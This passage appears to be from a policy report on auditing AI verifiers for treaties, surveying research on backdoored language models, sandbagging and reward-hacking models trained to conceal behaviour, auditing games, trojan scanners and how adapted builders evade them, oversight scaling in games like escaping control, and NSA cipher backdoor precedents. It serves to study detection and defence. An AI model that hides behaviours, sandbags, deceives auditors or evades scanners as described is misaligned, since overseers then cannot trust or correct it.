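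A network with billions of weights can easily have a VC dimension in the billions, so a six-digit trigger, which affects one log in a million, is far too common for the guarantee to apply. A twelve-digit trigger might be rare enough, but the strategy takes exponential time, so nobody could carry it out on a model of that size.

Christiano and colleagues found that, for auditors limited to polynomial time, every class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn is also efficiently defendable. The class of all polynomial-size circuits, which covers roughly any calculation a computer can finish in reasonable time, is not efficiently defendable under standard cryptographic assumptions. This is because a builder can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient auditor can follow how it works. Large neural networks can imitate a great many circuits. Ordinary training is unlikely to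 produce such scrambling by itself, but a state that wanted a backdoor would not be limited to ordinary training.

Decision trees, which work through yes-or-no questions about an input to reach an answer, fall between these extremes. If inputs are uniformly random, the auditor only has to count the questions used for each input. A backdoor that changes fewer than one answer in a trillion must put its trigger at least 20 questions deep in either the honest tree or the altered one. In an honest tree with 1,000 end points, fewer than one random input in a thousand gets that deep, so a deep input is suspicious. This check takes no longer than running the tree once and needs no test inputs, because it is based on how the tree reached its answer. Christiano and colleagues would like similar checks for richer models, but they had few examples to offer.

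The game doesn't fit a treaty very well. Its random choice of trigger rules out something a state that is both builder and host can do, which is to choose the trigger before training starts and write it into the logs later. A weaker state can make more use of the paper's remark that, even in the case where Christiano and colleagues proved defence infeasible, the auditor could easily spot the trigger if it had a secret that the builder used during construction. Complete records of how a model was built may therefore help an auditor more than any feasible amount of computing on the finished weights.

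### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) takes a different approach, which it compares to washing hands. Soap removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

A simple example is a program that adds numbers on a fixed range that wraps around, like a clock, and gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To add *x* and *y* reliably, the user picks a random number *u*, has the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then has it add the two results, which cancels out *u*. The program is never given *x* and *y* to add directly. Each of its three calculations involves random-looking numbers, so all three are correct about 61 per cent of the time. If the user repeats this 101 times with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, it will be right about 99 per cent of the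 time, even though the user never learns which inputs were bad.

For machine learning models, Goldwasser and colleagues require the cleaned model to be essentially the same whether or not the original had a backdoor. Their methods need the original model to be accurate on average, which an auditor can check with a modest number of labelled examples. They also need the correct answers, as opposed to the model's answers, to follow a simple pattern. The paper covers three families:

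- **Fourier-heavy functions.** Any function of yes-or-no inputs is a weighted sum of basic patterns, each of which depends on whether an odd or even number of certain inputs are "yes". A function is Fourier-heavy if every pattern it uses has at least some minimum weight. Examples include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs. The auditor queries the model to find out which patterns matter, discards the model, and works out the weights from its own labelled data. The result is a complete clean model.
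- **Nearly linear functions.** The auditor picks two random points on a straight line through the suspicious input, asks the model about those points, and extends the line to get the answer. It repeats this and takes the median. This cleans one answer at a time and needs no labelled data.
- **Nearly polynomial functions.** The same method works with more points and a curve instead of a straight line.

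The guarantee requires a very accurate original model. With 100 yes-or-no inputs and the more complex Fourier-heavy functions that are the paper's main example, the model can be wrong on no more than about three in a million input combinations. Errors can grow about 2,000-fold with 100 inputs in the basic linear method, and they can grow far more for polynomials. The methods also assume that inputs are spread uniformly over their range, which is rare in real data.

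### Could a weaker state clean a verifier it cannot audit?

The idea should appeal to a weaker state because the guarantee holds whatever the builder did and however much computing power the builder had. The auditor doesn't need the weights, only the ability to run the model on inputs of its choice. If the method applied to treaty verifiers, the weaker state could accept a model from the stronger one even if it couldn't find anything hidden in it, and the capability gap would matter much less.

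Judging compliance as a whole probably doesn't belong to any of the three families, though part of it does. The total computing power a data centre used is the sum over its jobs, which is a linear function, so B could in theory clean a model that estimated the total. But the states wouldn't need an AI model for that, because ordinary software can add up the figures and both states could read its code. They would want an AI model for judgements such as whether ten medium-sized jobs were really one large job, and nobody has shown that the correct answers to such questions follow a pattern simple enough for these methods.

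B also cannot expect a method that works on everything. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the correct answers have no structure, cleaning a model by querying it takes about as much data as training a new one. A state that could train a new one would have little need for its rival's model. They leave open whether cleaning would work for broader families that are common in real data, and whether white-box access would help.

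The theory also assumes that an adversary can choose the suspicious input but not which inputs are typical or what the correct answers are. Under a treaty, however, the host writes all the logs, and it could change its record-keeping so that the real logs looked nothing like those B had used to check the model's accuracy. The random numbers must also come from a source the host doesn't control, because a host that could predict them could plant false answers where the cleaning procedure would check.

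Cleaning would do less to prevent leaks if the verifier reported a number instead of a verdict. In the basic linear method, the cleaned answer is sure to fall within a narrow range, but the builder can still control where in that range it falls and could use the last few digits to carry a message. Random rounding would obscure the message but make the number somewhat less accurate.

With present methods, then, B could clean a simple numerical part of the verifier but not the part that required an AI model.

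### Undetectable to whom

Most of these negative results apply only to auditors with limited computing power. "Undetectable" usually means that finding the backdoor would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is too hard, such as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). An auditor who could solve the problem could find the backdoor.

There is one partial exception, for a restricted class of networks that does not include those behind today's language models. For this class, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that even unlimited computing power would hardly help an auditor tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one. The backdoor gives its builder pairs of very different inputs that the model treats as nearly identical. An auditor with unlimited computing power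 could find such pairs, but honestly trained networks of this class contain them too. The auditor could therefore show that the model was exploitable, but not that anyone had made it so on purpose. That could be an awkward finding between rival governments, since it would not distinguish an honest builder from a dishonest one.

The theory of unequal computing power is less developed. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, studied inputs that fool a model, as opposed to planted backdoors. They compared a strong party with opponents whose computing power is less than the square root of its own. For any yes-or-no task that the weaker side could learn, they proved that the strong party can produce normal-looking inputs that fool every model the weaker side could build, or build a model that no weaker attacker can fool undetected,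 or both. Both outcomes favour the strong party. As host, it might be able to fool any verifier its rival built.

No two major powers differ in computing power by as much as the gap in the theorem. Training a large AI model can take around 10²⁶ operations. The square root of that is 10¹³, which a single modern chip can perform in under a second. Even a state with a thousand times as many chips as its rival has a far smaller advantage than that. Extra chips also help little against cryptography, because a builder can make its secret longer, as with the twelve-digit trigger.

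A stronger state is more likely to get ahead through better mathematics. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues wrote that neural networks had not broken any standardised cryptographic method and that nobody expected them to. Five months later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced the weaknesses their models had found. Those weaknesses do not affect the newer post-quantum standards. The backdoors Bogdanov and colleagues describe rely on the same kind of lattice problem as post-quantum cryptography, so they are probably as safe from discovery as before, but it is harder to be confident that every cryptographic assumption will last.

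If state A secretly learned to solve one of these problems, it could gain even when B had built the verifier. A could detect a backdoor that B believed was undetectable, and secretly use it. B might be at risk even if it had built the model honestly. If the network belonged to the class that Bogdanov and colleagues studied, A could find the hidden pairs of inputs that occur in it naturally. As host, A might then be able to make a log of a forbidden training run look to the verifier like an innocent one. B's experts could search for such pairs, find none and truthfully report that no known method could find them, but they would have no way of knowing whether A had a better method.

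## How well a weaker auditor finds what a stronger builder hid

Proofs show what a builder can hide in principle. To study how often real auditors find what real builders have hidden, researchers run auditing games, in which one team plants a behaviour in a model and another team looks for it without knowing what it is. Few of these experiments deliberately set a strong side against a weak one, but several vary the auditor's access, the auditor's skill or the builder's effort, which are much the same things that make up a capability gap between states.

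### Blind auditing games

Two later games borrowed from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which Marks and colleagues trained a language model to reward-hack (exploit flaws in how its training scored its answers) and then to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what it was hiding, and three found out, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. That result depended on both what the teams could examine and how skilled they were, so a state with weaker auditors can't use it to predict how its own would do. The teams also weren't tested on innocent models built to mislead them.

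*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, added honest models and had the builders try to beat the auditors. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test. A red team of three or four people produced five models. Two of them did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest, but the red team could give any of the five harmless oddities, such as switching languages, to confuse the auditors. A blue team of the same size had to say which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

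In a trial round, the red team made only a token effort. The blue team had 40 person-hours to study transcripts and try different prompts, which mostly worked, though it missed one sandbagger. In the final game, the red team tried to win. The blue team now had 160 person-hours and could read the models' internal activity, yet it classified only one of the five models correctly, catching one sandbagger, missing the other and accusing all three honest models. Only one of the four accused models was a sandbagger, compared with two of the five overall, so an accused model was less likely to be guilty than one picked at random.

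The blue team then received another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed, but its score rose only to two out of five, which it could have achieved by accusing every model.

The auditors did worse in the final game than in the trial despite having more time and better access, probably because of the builders' effort. The design gave neither side an advantage in skill. If the result is typical, auditors can do badly against a determined builder even without a capability gap, and a gap would make the problem worse. The result may not be typical, because the experiment had only one blue team and ten models, which Taylor and colleagues consider too few to estimate detection rates.

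The blue team's most promising white-box tool was a probe, a simple classifier that checks a model's internal activity for signs of deception. Probes correctly flagged one sandbagger on many tests, but they also raised false alarms, and the team struggled to tell which readings to trust. To win outright, the team had to be at least 90 per cent confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging and no more than 50 per cent confident that any honest model was. It also had to give evidence that a referee found clear. An inspector who accused a rival state of tampering would have to meet at least as high a standard.

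Training on a single correct worked example from the relevant exam brought every sandbagging model up to full performance. It sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been deliberately underperforming.

A treaty auditor shouldn't expect the training that fixes a sandbagging model to fix a backdoored verifier. A sandbagging model does badly on ordinary questions and well when it is given the password, so training on ordinary questions can correct its poor answers. A backdoored verifier judges ordinary logs correctly and fails only on the trigger, so more training on ordinary logs might leave the backdoor in place.

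### Whether access or skill matters more

Human auditors are scarce, and they can't repeat a test once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor and ran it more than 11,000 times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in almost any conversation, while others are rarer, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. They also trained every model not to confess to its hidden behaviour.

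The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned the target by chat, and in most setups it also had one other tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Agent's tools | Success rate (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5 |
| Chat and direct use of one sampling tool | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Chat and text completion run by a helper model | 58.0 |
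| Chat and user sampling run by a helper model | 53.2 |
| Chat and prefilling run by a helper model | 51.6 |
| Chat and summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9 |
| Chat and "honesty steering" of the target's internal activity | 22.3 |

The three sampling tools get text out of a model in unusual ways. Text completion has the model continue a passage outside the chat format, user sampling has it write the user's side of a conversation, and prefilling sets the first words of its reply. None of them helped when the agent had to use them directly. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it.

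Text completion raised the auditor's success rate to 58 per cent when a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts and ran them all. The auditor had the same access to the target as before, so the extra 23 points or so came from using that access better and asking more questions.

White-box access helped much less. On the models that were easiest to audit, the white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On the models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by three or four points. Some tools sent the agent after false leads, such as honesty steering, which often made models report faults they didn't have. A treaty clause that lets both states inspect the weights may therefore be much more useful to the state with better auditors.

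The builder's choices mattered at least as much as the auditor's tools. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. The types had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in training method. On the hardest type, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The behaviour most like a treaty backdoor depended on who was asking. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic, and behaved normally with everyone else. Plain chat rarely exposed this, and none of the white-box tools helped. User sampling, in which the model wrote the user's lines, exposed it in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another when combined with a helper model. The model invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent investigated that clue. An auditor might similarly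 ask a verifier to write sample logs and check them for anything odd, but nobody has shown that this would reveal a pattern in the last digits of job numbers.

AuditBench gives no false alarm rate, because all 56 of its models have a planted behaviour. It also allows ten guesses, which is generous, because an inspector who made ten different accusations would persuade nobody. Sheshadri and colleagues used only one model as the investigator, so their results can't show how much a stronger one would help, though they suggest that agents may need less help with their tools as they become more capable.

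### What a rating gap does to the odds

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, varied the strength of both sides. They had AI models play games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from deceiving it or escaping its control. Each model played both roles against many others and received a separate rating for each role, on the Elo scale that chess uses. If the overseer's rating in a game is G and the opponent's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is

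p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent has a 50 per cent chance of winning. That chance falls to 24 per cent if the opponent is 200 points ahead, and to 9 per cent if the opponent is 400 points ahead.

These ratings measure skill at one game. For general ability, the researchers used each model's score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two answers they prefer. They modelled game rating against general ability as a line with three parts. The line is flat below some minimum level of general ability, where a model can't really play. Above that level it rises steadily, then goes flat again once the model plays about as well as anyone can. The slope of the middle part is how much the game rating rises with each extra point of general ability.

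The table gives the overseer's estimated chance of success when the opponent is 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | Overseer's task | Success (per cent) | Role that gains more from general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7 | Overseer |
| Mafia | Find the one traitor among six players | 13.5 | Overseer |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a backdoor in a short program | 10.0 | Opponent |
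| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4 | Overseer |

In these estimates, the overseer can work through a chain, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the best odds. A weaker state would have trouble building a chain up to its rival's level, because it would need trustworthy models stronger than its own. With only a single step, its chance of success would be no higher than these estimates.

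A fixed gap in general ability can do more harm over time if the builder's rating in the backdoor game rises faster with general ability than the auditor's. Suppose an auditor is rated 150 points above a builder of equal general ability, so it wins 70 per cent of games. Suppose also that each point of general ability adds 0.75 points to the builder's game rating but only 0.25 to the auditor's. If the builder moves 400 general points ahead, it gains 300 points in the game and leads by 150, so the auditor wins 30 per cent. If both sides then improve by another 400 general points, the builder gains 300 more points in the game and the auditor only 100. The builder's lead grows to 350 points and the auditor wins 12 per cent, although the general gap is still 400. These two rates are invented, but Engels and colleagues also found that success rates fall further as the systems under oversight get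 stronger.

The backdoor game is the closest of the four to auditing a verifier. The builder received a short Python program and had up to five attempts to alter it so that it still passed its original tests but gave a wrong answer on one input of the builder's choice. The auditor then read the program and judged five times whether it contained a backdoor, and the majority judgment counted as its answer.

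In the experiment, stronger builders won more often, mainly because they more often produced a backdoor that worked at all. Among working backdoors, those written by stronger builders were no more likely to fool the auditor. Against any given builder, strong auditors did only slightly better than weak ones. Any state capable of building a treaty verifier could surely plant a working backdoor, so the stronger builders' main advantage would disappear between major powers. The experiment therefore provides only weak evidence that a gap in general ability makes a working backdoor harder to find.

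The 10 per cent figure also calls for caution. It must come from extending the fitted lines well beyond the games that the models actually played, because in those games even the strongest builders won hardly more than half the time against the weakest auditors. The builder also loses whenever the auditor calls its program suspicious, so an auditor that flagged every program would never lose.

Most of the successful backdoors were simple conditional statements that a human reviewer would often find obvious, but one written by GPT-4o got past all but three of the auditors. The weights of a neural network are far harder to read than a page of Python. Engels and colleagues also prompted their models to deceive rather than training them to, so their results probably understate what a determined opponent could do.

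Extra ability helped the auditor less in reading code for a hidden fault than in the other games. Overseers improved with general ability in Mafia and Wargames. In Debate, stronger judges did better on most sets of questions, while debaters gained almost nothing from being stronger. The damage done by a capability gap therefore depends partly on the auditor's task.

### Automatic scanners

A scanner is a program that takes a model and reports whether it seems to have a backdoor, without an investigator questioning the model. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, supported work on scanners through TrojAI, a programme it began in 2020 and extended in 2022. Government and laboratory test teams planted backdoors in models for images, language, cybersecurity and other uses. Outside research teams submitted scanners, which the test teams tried on models they had kept back. Reese,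 Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) set out the findings in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*.

Two approaches worked to some extent. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It was fast and worked best on small models when the detector had other models for comparison, but in large models the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant. Trigger inversion, which searches the model itself for triggers, was arguably the most successful, especially as models grew, but it takes a lot of computing power. Detectors that worked on images often failed on language.

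The report called traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's large language models, because there are so many possible inputs and because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. This matters for a treaty because a verifier that reads logs and judges whether ten jobs were really one would probably be a large language model. Removing trojans is also an unsolved problem. The methods that TrojAI tested can reduce the threat, but the defender can't be sure that nothing remains. The teams also found that models often develop "natural" trojans, which are accidental weaknesses that an attacker could exploit like planted ones.

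Within weeks of that report, Microsoft published a scanner that does better on one type of backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The scanner coaxes the model into repeating fragments of its training data. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, and *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), the research paper behind the scanner, found that they often repeat full examples, trigger included.
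2. It picks out suspicious strings from these fragments.
3. It scores each string by its effect on the model. A real trigger tends to capture the model's attention regardless of the rest of the prompt, and to make the output much more predictable.
4. It returns a ranked list of likely triggers.

The scanner needs the weights but no advance knowledge of the backdoor. It also doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because partial or garbled versions often activate the backdoor.

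*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88 per cent) whose backdoor produced a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In a harder test, where the trigger made the model write various kinds of insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of six models. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 13.

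The models in these tests had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Microsoft warns that the scanner may miss some kinds of backdoor and recommends it as one component of a wider defence. A treaty verifier would also be harder to scan, because the scanner looks for strings that make a varied output suddenly predictable, and the verifier's output varies little to begin with: it only ever answers "compliant" or "not compliant". The trigger in the data centre example is also spread over six job numbers, with other text in between, so it might not look like a suspicious string.

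A scanner can also fail once the builder knows about it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a tool that reads only a model's weights and names a word, or part of a word, from the trigger. On two small language models, it succeeded on all 14 ordinary backdoors but on none of the 16 from a builder that had adapted to the tool. The backdoor still worked every time in the eight adapted models for which the paper reports this figure, so evading the tool had not made it less reliable. Some of the adapted models still contained traces of the trigger, but the tool no longer ranked them first.

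The builder only had to know the test in advance to cut detection from 14 out of 14 to 0 out of 16, and this required no difference in general ability between builder and auditor. A state that supplies a verifier could first try it against every published scanner, so a published detection rate only shows how well a scanner works against a builder that doesn't know about it. The auditor has one advantage, because it can come back later with new tools, while the builder has to stop changing the weights once both states approve them.

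### Catching the trigger when it appears

Some detectors watch a model while it works and flag individual inputs. Researchers usually score them by the chance that a random triggered input looks more suspicious than a random ordinary one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports nearly perfect scores on language models with a simple trigger, a complex, context-dependent trigger, or a backdoor built to evade detectors that monitor internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that other researchers' probes scored above 0.99 on "sleeper agents", models with planted backdoors, even when the probes were trained on examples without the trigger.

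These scores are much higher than those from the auditing games, but recognising a trigger as it arrives is easier than finding it beforehand. A detector with a high score can also raise many false alarms for each true one when triggers are rare. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of triggered logs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary ones. If the host submits 10,000 logs in a year and one contains the trigger, the inspector will receive about 100 false alarms and probably one true alarm. The information barrier would stop the inspector from reading the flagged logs to check which alarm was true.

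An auditor could instead start from the harmful answer and work backwards to the inputs that produce it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this with meaningful triggers, such as a statement that the year is 2028, rather than arbitrary strings. The auditor knew what the backdoor made the model do and had to work out what triggered it. Their methods recovered the triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic ones. Treaty auditors would be in a similar position, since they already know that the harmful answer is a false "compliant".

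### From the laboratory to a treaty

None of these experiments reproduces a contest between two unequal states. Engels and colleagues varied the strength of both sides, but they used short programs instead of model weights. Taylor and colleagues included builders who tried to win and clean models that could cause false alarms, but their teams were roughly equal. A closer test would give model builders and auditors of several strengths the same access to the weights, include clean models, and measure how the detection and false alarm rates changed as the gap in strength widened.

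Laboratory auditors usually know more than an inspector would. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), the AuditBench investigator is told at the start that the model may contain an inserted behaviour and to look for some kind of preference. To succeed, it still has to name the exact preference, such as a liking for owls. An inspector would know what kind of harm to look for, since a backdoor could only falsify verdicts or leak secrets. But the inspector wouldn't know whether there was anything to find, and would have to decide when to stop looking.

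Many detectors also depend on information that a rival might not provide. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) says that existing detectors for hidden behaviour generally work only if the auditor knows which behaviour to look for, and that most also need labelled examples of it. Its method needs neither, but it does need a clean reference model. If state A built the verifier by adapting a public model that state B trusted, B could use that model as the reference. If A trained the verifier from scratch, any reference would have to come from A, and B would have to audit that too.

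Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find because of how researchers plant them. Most researchers give a finished model a little extra training. Sheshadri and colleagues note that this changes a small part of the model in a way that auditors can often recognise. Behaviour that arises more diffusely may leave fewer clues. The laboratory builders also had no national secret to protect and no intelligence service to help them, so detection rates in these studies are probably higher than a weaker state could expect against a serious attempt at concealment.

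Other differences favour the inspector. The 160 person-hours in the sandbagging game are a month's work for one person, whereas a government could assign hundreds of people to a verifier for years. It could also use a much stronger investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5. A verifier with two possible answers may be easier to test thoroughly than a chatbot that can say anything. But the builder could also use extra time and better models, and the backdoor game suggests that general ability doesn't always help the side that is searching.

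## Cryptographic standards as a precedent for accepting a stronger party's design

For half a century, governments and companies have used ciphers that the US National Security Agency (NSA) designed or advised on. The NSA breaks foreign codes and also protects American ones, so anyone offered one of its designs has to consider whether it was meant to protect their messages or to help the NSA read them. In several cases the answer later became known. Unlike the laboratory games, these cases involved real states with secrets to protect, but there are only a few of them and all involved the NSA.

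### DES and its unexplained tables

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, since renamed NIST, asked for a cipher to protect the US government's unclassified data. The NSA chose not to submit one. "We felt there wouldn't be a lot of trust," one of its officials, Richard George, recalled in Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011). The bureau picked an IBM design, which the NSA helped evaluate, and adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

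DES depends on eight substitution tables, or S-boxes, each of which maps six bits to four. They are the only nonlinear part of the cipher, which would be trivial to break without them. The government published the tables in full. But they had changed during development, with some involvement from the NSA, and nobody would explain how the designers had chosen the entries, which were clearly not random.

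In September 1976 the bureau invited 42 specialists from government, industry and universities to look for weaknesses. Branstad, Gait and Katzke (1977), in *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security*, recorded the designer as saying that random table entries would have made the cipher less secure, and that his team had spent 17 person-years on analysis without finding a shortcut. He said he had agreed not to publish some of his criteria because they happened to coincide with classified ones. One participant had studied the tables and found no weakness, but thought their structure might be similar to one that could hide a trapdoor. Most of the others accepted the designer's explanation, and the group favoured adopting the cipher.

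Some participants wanted to build each table by combining three others, one chosen by IBM, one by the bureau and one by the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. That would have made it harder for any one party to rig the result, but it would probably have weakened the cipher, because the combined tables were unlikely to keep the special properties that IBM's tables turned out to have.

The suspicion reached Congress as an allegation that the NSA had tampered with the algorithm to create a trapdoor only it could use. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) concluded that the NSA had not tampered with the design, though it had "indirectly assisted" with the structure of the tables. The full study was classified, so the public had to trust the committee's summary.

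A better answer came from outside government around 1990, when Biham and Shamir described a new kind of attack in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a known way. Before each table, the cipher mixes the same bits of the secret key into both messages, so the difference between them stays the same. If a table often turns a particular input difference into a particular output difference, the attacker can follow the difference through the cipher and work out parts of the key. Biham and Shamir could break an eight-round version of DES in minutes on a personal computer, and their attack was faster than trying every key for versions with up to 15 rounds, one fewer than the real cipher.

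That narrow margin was deliberate. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, revealed that he and his IBM colleagues knew about the technique by 1974 and chose the tables to resist it. For any input difference, at most 8 of the 32 possible input pairs may give the same output difference, so an attacker's prediction is right at most a quarter of the time. Other rules ensure that the difference passes through an average of at least 1.6 tables per round. Over 12 rounds that makes about 19 tables, and the chance of predicting all of them is at most (1/4)¹⁹, or about one in 275 billion. By 1994, Biham and Shamir had extended their attack to the full cipher, but it needed about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker.

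After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept its design criteria for the S-boxes (substitution tables) in the Data Encryption Standard (DES) secret, because publishing them would have revealed differential cryptanalysis, a method of attacking ciphers, and reduced the United States' lead in cryptography. Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM design team, published the criteria in 1994, giving outsiders an explanation they could test 17 years after the standard was adopted. He was defending his own work, but readers could check the criteria against the published tables.

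The critics were right about the key, however. DES has a 56-bit key, and each bit removed from a key halves the work of trying every possibility. The Senate committee found that the NSA had convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient. Johnson's *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, the agency's internal history, reports that the NSA pushed for 48 bits and settled for 56. Participants in the 1976 workshop heard estimates of $20 million to $200 million for a machine that could search all the keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built one for less than $250,000 that found a key in under three days. NIST's retrospective, *Data Encryption Standard*, acknowledges both that the changes to the tables strengthened the cipher and that the critics had been right about improvements in electronics. The NSA had therefore helped protect DES against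 an attack few people knew about, but left it more exposed to the widely understood method of trying every key.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

Secure communication needs random numbers, because an eavesdropper who can predict them can often reconstruct the keys made from them. In 2006 NIST standardised several random number generators, including one from the NSA called Dual_EC_DRBG. Researchers had already criticised it. The timeline in *Dual EC DRBG*, an archived Wikipedia article, lists a March 2006 paper in which Kristian Gjøsteen predicted its output bits slightly better than chance, by a margin of 0.0011. That margin is too large for a cryptographic generator, but it would be of little use to an eavesdropper.

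The more serious problem lay in two constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. Multiplying such a point by a whole number is easy, but working backwards to the number is practically impossible. The generator holds a secret number *s*. At each step it outputs most of the digits of *s*Q and uses *s*P to make its next secret number. If whoever chose the constants knew a number *d* for which P = *d*Q, they could take one output, try the 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, and multiply the right one by *d*. Since *d* × *s*Q = *s*P, the result would reveal the next secret number and therefore all later output.

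Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out at a conference in August 2007. A suitable *d* always exists, but nobody could tell from studying the constants whether anyone knew it. The standard had an appendix on generating new constants, but few users did so. NIST kept the generator in the standard, and RSA Security kept it as the default in a popular software toolkit.

In September 2013 newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (Bernstein and Lange, 2016) recounts that the reports described a programme costing $250 million a year that aimed, among other things, to "insert vulnerabilities" into systems and influence standards. The reports gave Dual_EC as an example. That month NIST advised against using Dual_EC, and in 2015 it removed the generator from the final revised standard. Reuters reported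 in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million under a contract that made Dual_EC the default generator in RSA's toolkit.

Six years before the leak, outside experts found how the backdoor could work, but they could not show that anyone held its key, *d*. No outsider has yet published *d*. The sabotage also put its own side at risk. In 2015 the American company Juniper Networks discovered unauthorised code in its firewalls, which used a version of Dual_EC. Researchers found that an intruder had replaced the constant Q, in effect changing the lock on the backdoor. A third party might likewise take over a backdoor that a state plants in a shared verifier.

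### Crypto AG

Many governments bought their cipher machines from Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland. In 1970 the CIA and the West German intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company through a foundation in Liechtenstein. NSA experts helped design machines whose messages the agencies could read. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed the arrangement in February 2020, using a classified CIA history.

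More than 120 countries bought machines from Crypto AG, including Iran, India, Pakistan, Argentina and the Vatican. Customers could take the machines apart and run statistical tests on the output, so the designers aimed for weaknesses that the usual tests would miss and that would look like honest mistakes if anyone found them.

Some customers were suspicious. Argentina complained after the Falklands War of 1982, but a company representative persuaded its officials that the main machines were unbreakable. In 1992 Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months, but he knew nothing about the real owners. Iran soon resumed its purchases. The Baltimore Sun reported in 1995 that the NSA had rigged the machines, but confirmation from the agencies' own records came only in 2020.

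The Soviet Union and China never bought Crypto AG's machines because they distrusted the company's links to the West. They could reach the right decision without finding a flaw in the machines, but they also had the means to make their own. The countries that Crypto AG deceived mostly had less expertise and fewer alternatives. They couldn't examine the machines themselves, so they relied on the supplier being Swiss.

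### Simon and Speck

The NSA published two families of ciphers, Simon and Speck, in June 2013, the month newspapers began to print Snowden's documents. It designed them for small devices with little computing power, such as sensors and radio tags, and later proposed them to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

Delegates could read the complete designs, and cryptographers published dozens of studies. The best attacks worked only on versions with fewer rounds than the full ciphers. Reuters reported in 2017 that delegates from countries including Germany, Japan and Israel nevertheless feared that the NSA was promoting the ciphers because it knew how to break them. They cited Dual_EC and complained that the agency had gone years without publishing an explanation of its design choices. Many found the account it gave in 2017 inadequate. The NSA withdrew the weaker versions,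 but the delegates rejected the rest in 2018. A separate ISO committee approved both ciphers for radio tags that year.

Nobody had shown a practical attack on any full version of either cipher by the time of the vote, so the delegates may have rejected two sound ciphers. Their decision was still reasonable, because ISO already had other ciphers for small devices. Refusing meant giving up some speed and battery life, whereas a hidden flaw could have exposed millions of devices. Two states with only one workable treaty verifier would lose much more by refusing it.

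### The seeds of the NIST curves

The longest-running suspicion concerned a set of elliptic curves that NIST published in 2000. One of them, P-256, helps to secure much of the web. Each curve in the main group has the form

y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p),

and for nearly every value of *b* the curve is secure as far as anyone knows. To show that it had not picked *b* to suit itself, the designer started with a number called a seed and put it through a hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can steer the result. This left one loophole. A designer who knew that one curve in a million was weak could have tried about a million seeds and kept one that gave a weak curve. The NSA supplied the seeds without saying where they came from.

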